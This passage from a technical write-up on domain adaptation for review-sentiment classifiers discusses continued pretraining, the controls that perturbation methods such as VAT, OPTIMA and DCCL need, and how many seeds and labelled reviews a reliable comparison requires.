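| Whether one sentence follows from another, 20 pairs | 74.1% (0.7) | 70.2% (1.7) | 78.1% (0.3) |

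The averages lack a source-only baseline, but one experiment comes close to one. Uppaal and colleagues adapted from clothing reviews to film reviews and changed only the text used in the first phase. Target accuracy was 76.5% with source text alone and 83.3% with text from both domains, while source accuracy was 93.3% and 93.5%, respectively. Anyone choosing by source accuracy would have seen almost no difference between two models that were 6.8 points apart on the target.

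Uppaal and colleagues suggest that filling in blanks teaches the task indirectly. To restore "loved" in a film review, the model has to use words such as "fascinating", which also reveal the sentiment. The two domains remained separate in a plot of the vectors, so the gain doesn't seem to come from matching them. The gain also held for GPT-2, which scored 75.8% on the same pair, compared with 66.0% for UDAPTER.

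This conflicts with WILDS, where continued pretraining did not help. Sagawa and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's original training text already resembled reviews and comments. The WILDS domains are also much more alike than clothing and films, so the model had less to learn from the target text. Newer results are mixed, with no gain on most of Wu and Choudhury's tests of reward models but a clear gain on the Romanian reviews in *RoIt-XMASA*.

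### The controls that a perturbation method needs

A perturbation method combines several changes to ordinary training, and any of them could cause a gain. The six controls below separate them.

| Control | Explanation that it tests | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only training, same encoder and tuning effort | The baseline was weak | Liu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (OPTIMA), Long and colleagues (DCCL) |
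| VAT without the domain term | Any smoothing would have helped | Guo and colleagues; Liu and colleagues removed the domain gradient |
| A random direction of equal length | The added loss helps, whatever the direction | Miyato and colleagues used random noise as a control for VAT; Long and colleagues did not for DCCL |
| Continued pretraining on the same target text | A simpler use of the text would do as well | Karouzos and colleagues against DANN; Wu and Choudhury against a critic |
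| Several seeds | Luck | Long and colleagues, five runs; Guo and colleagues, three |
| A target with changed class shares | The method relies on equal shares | Garg and colleagues, for DANN and CDAN |

OPTIMA's comparison with VAT is the best evidence so far that the domain term matters. Guo and colleagues also report that OPTIMA improved accuracy on the source domain, so part of its gain is probably ordinary regularisation. The VAT comparison helps separate that part from the effect of the domain term. For DCCL, the most important gap is the lack of a comparison with a random perturbation direction.

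Every control should get the same search over settings as the full method. To test the effect of class shares, the researcher would resample both the unlabelled and the test electronics reviews, for example to 50%, 80% and 95% positive, and rerun every method on each mixture. Testing on balanced reviews, as Long and colleagues did, hides any harm from a tendency to predict each class equally often.

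The number of seeds limits how small a gain the experiment can detect. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.5, so a gain under one point could easily be noise. Running DCCL and four controls (source-only, VAT, the random direction and continued pretraining) with five seeds each takes 25 runs. If every run took half an hour, as DCCL does, testing one pair of domains with one mixture of classes would take about 12.5 hours on one GPU.

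The shop would still need some labelled electronics reviews for the final comparison, and it should use them only once, after fixing every setting. If two classifiers disagree on 8% of reviews, their accuracy has to differ by about 2.5 points on 500 labelled reviews before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 2,000 labelled reviews, about 1.3 points is enough.
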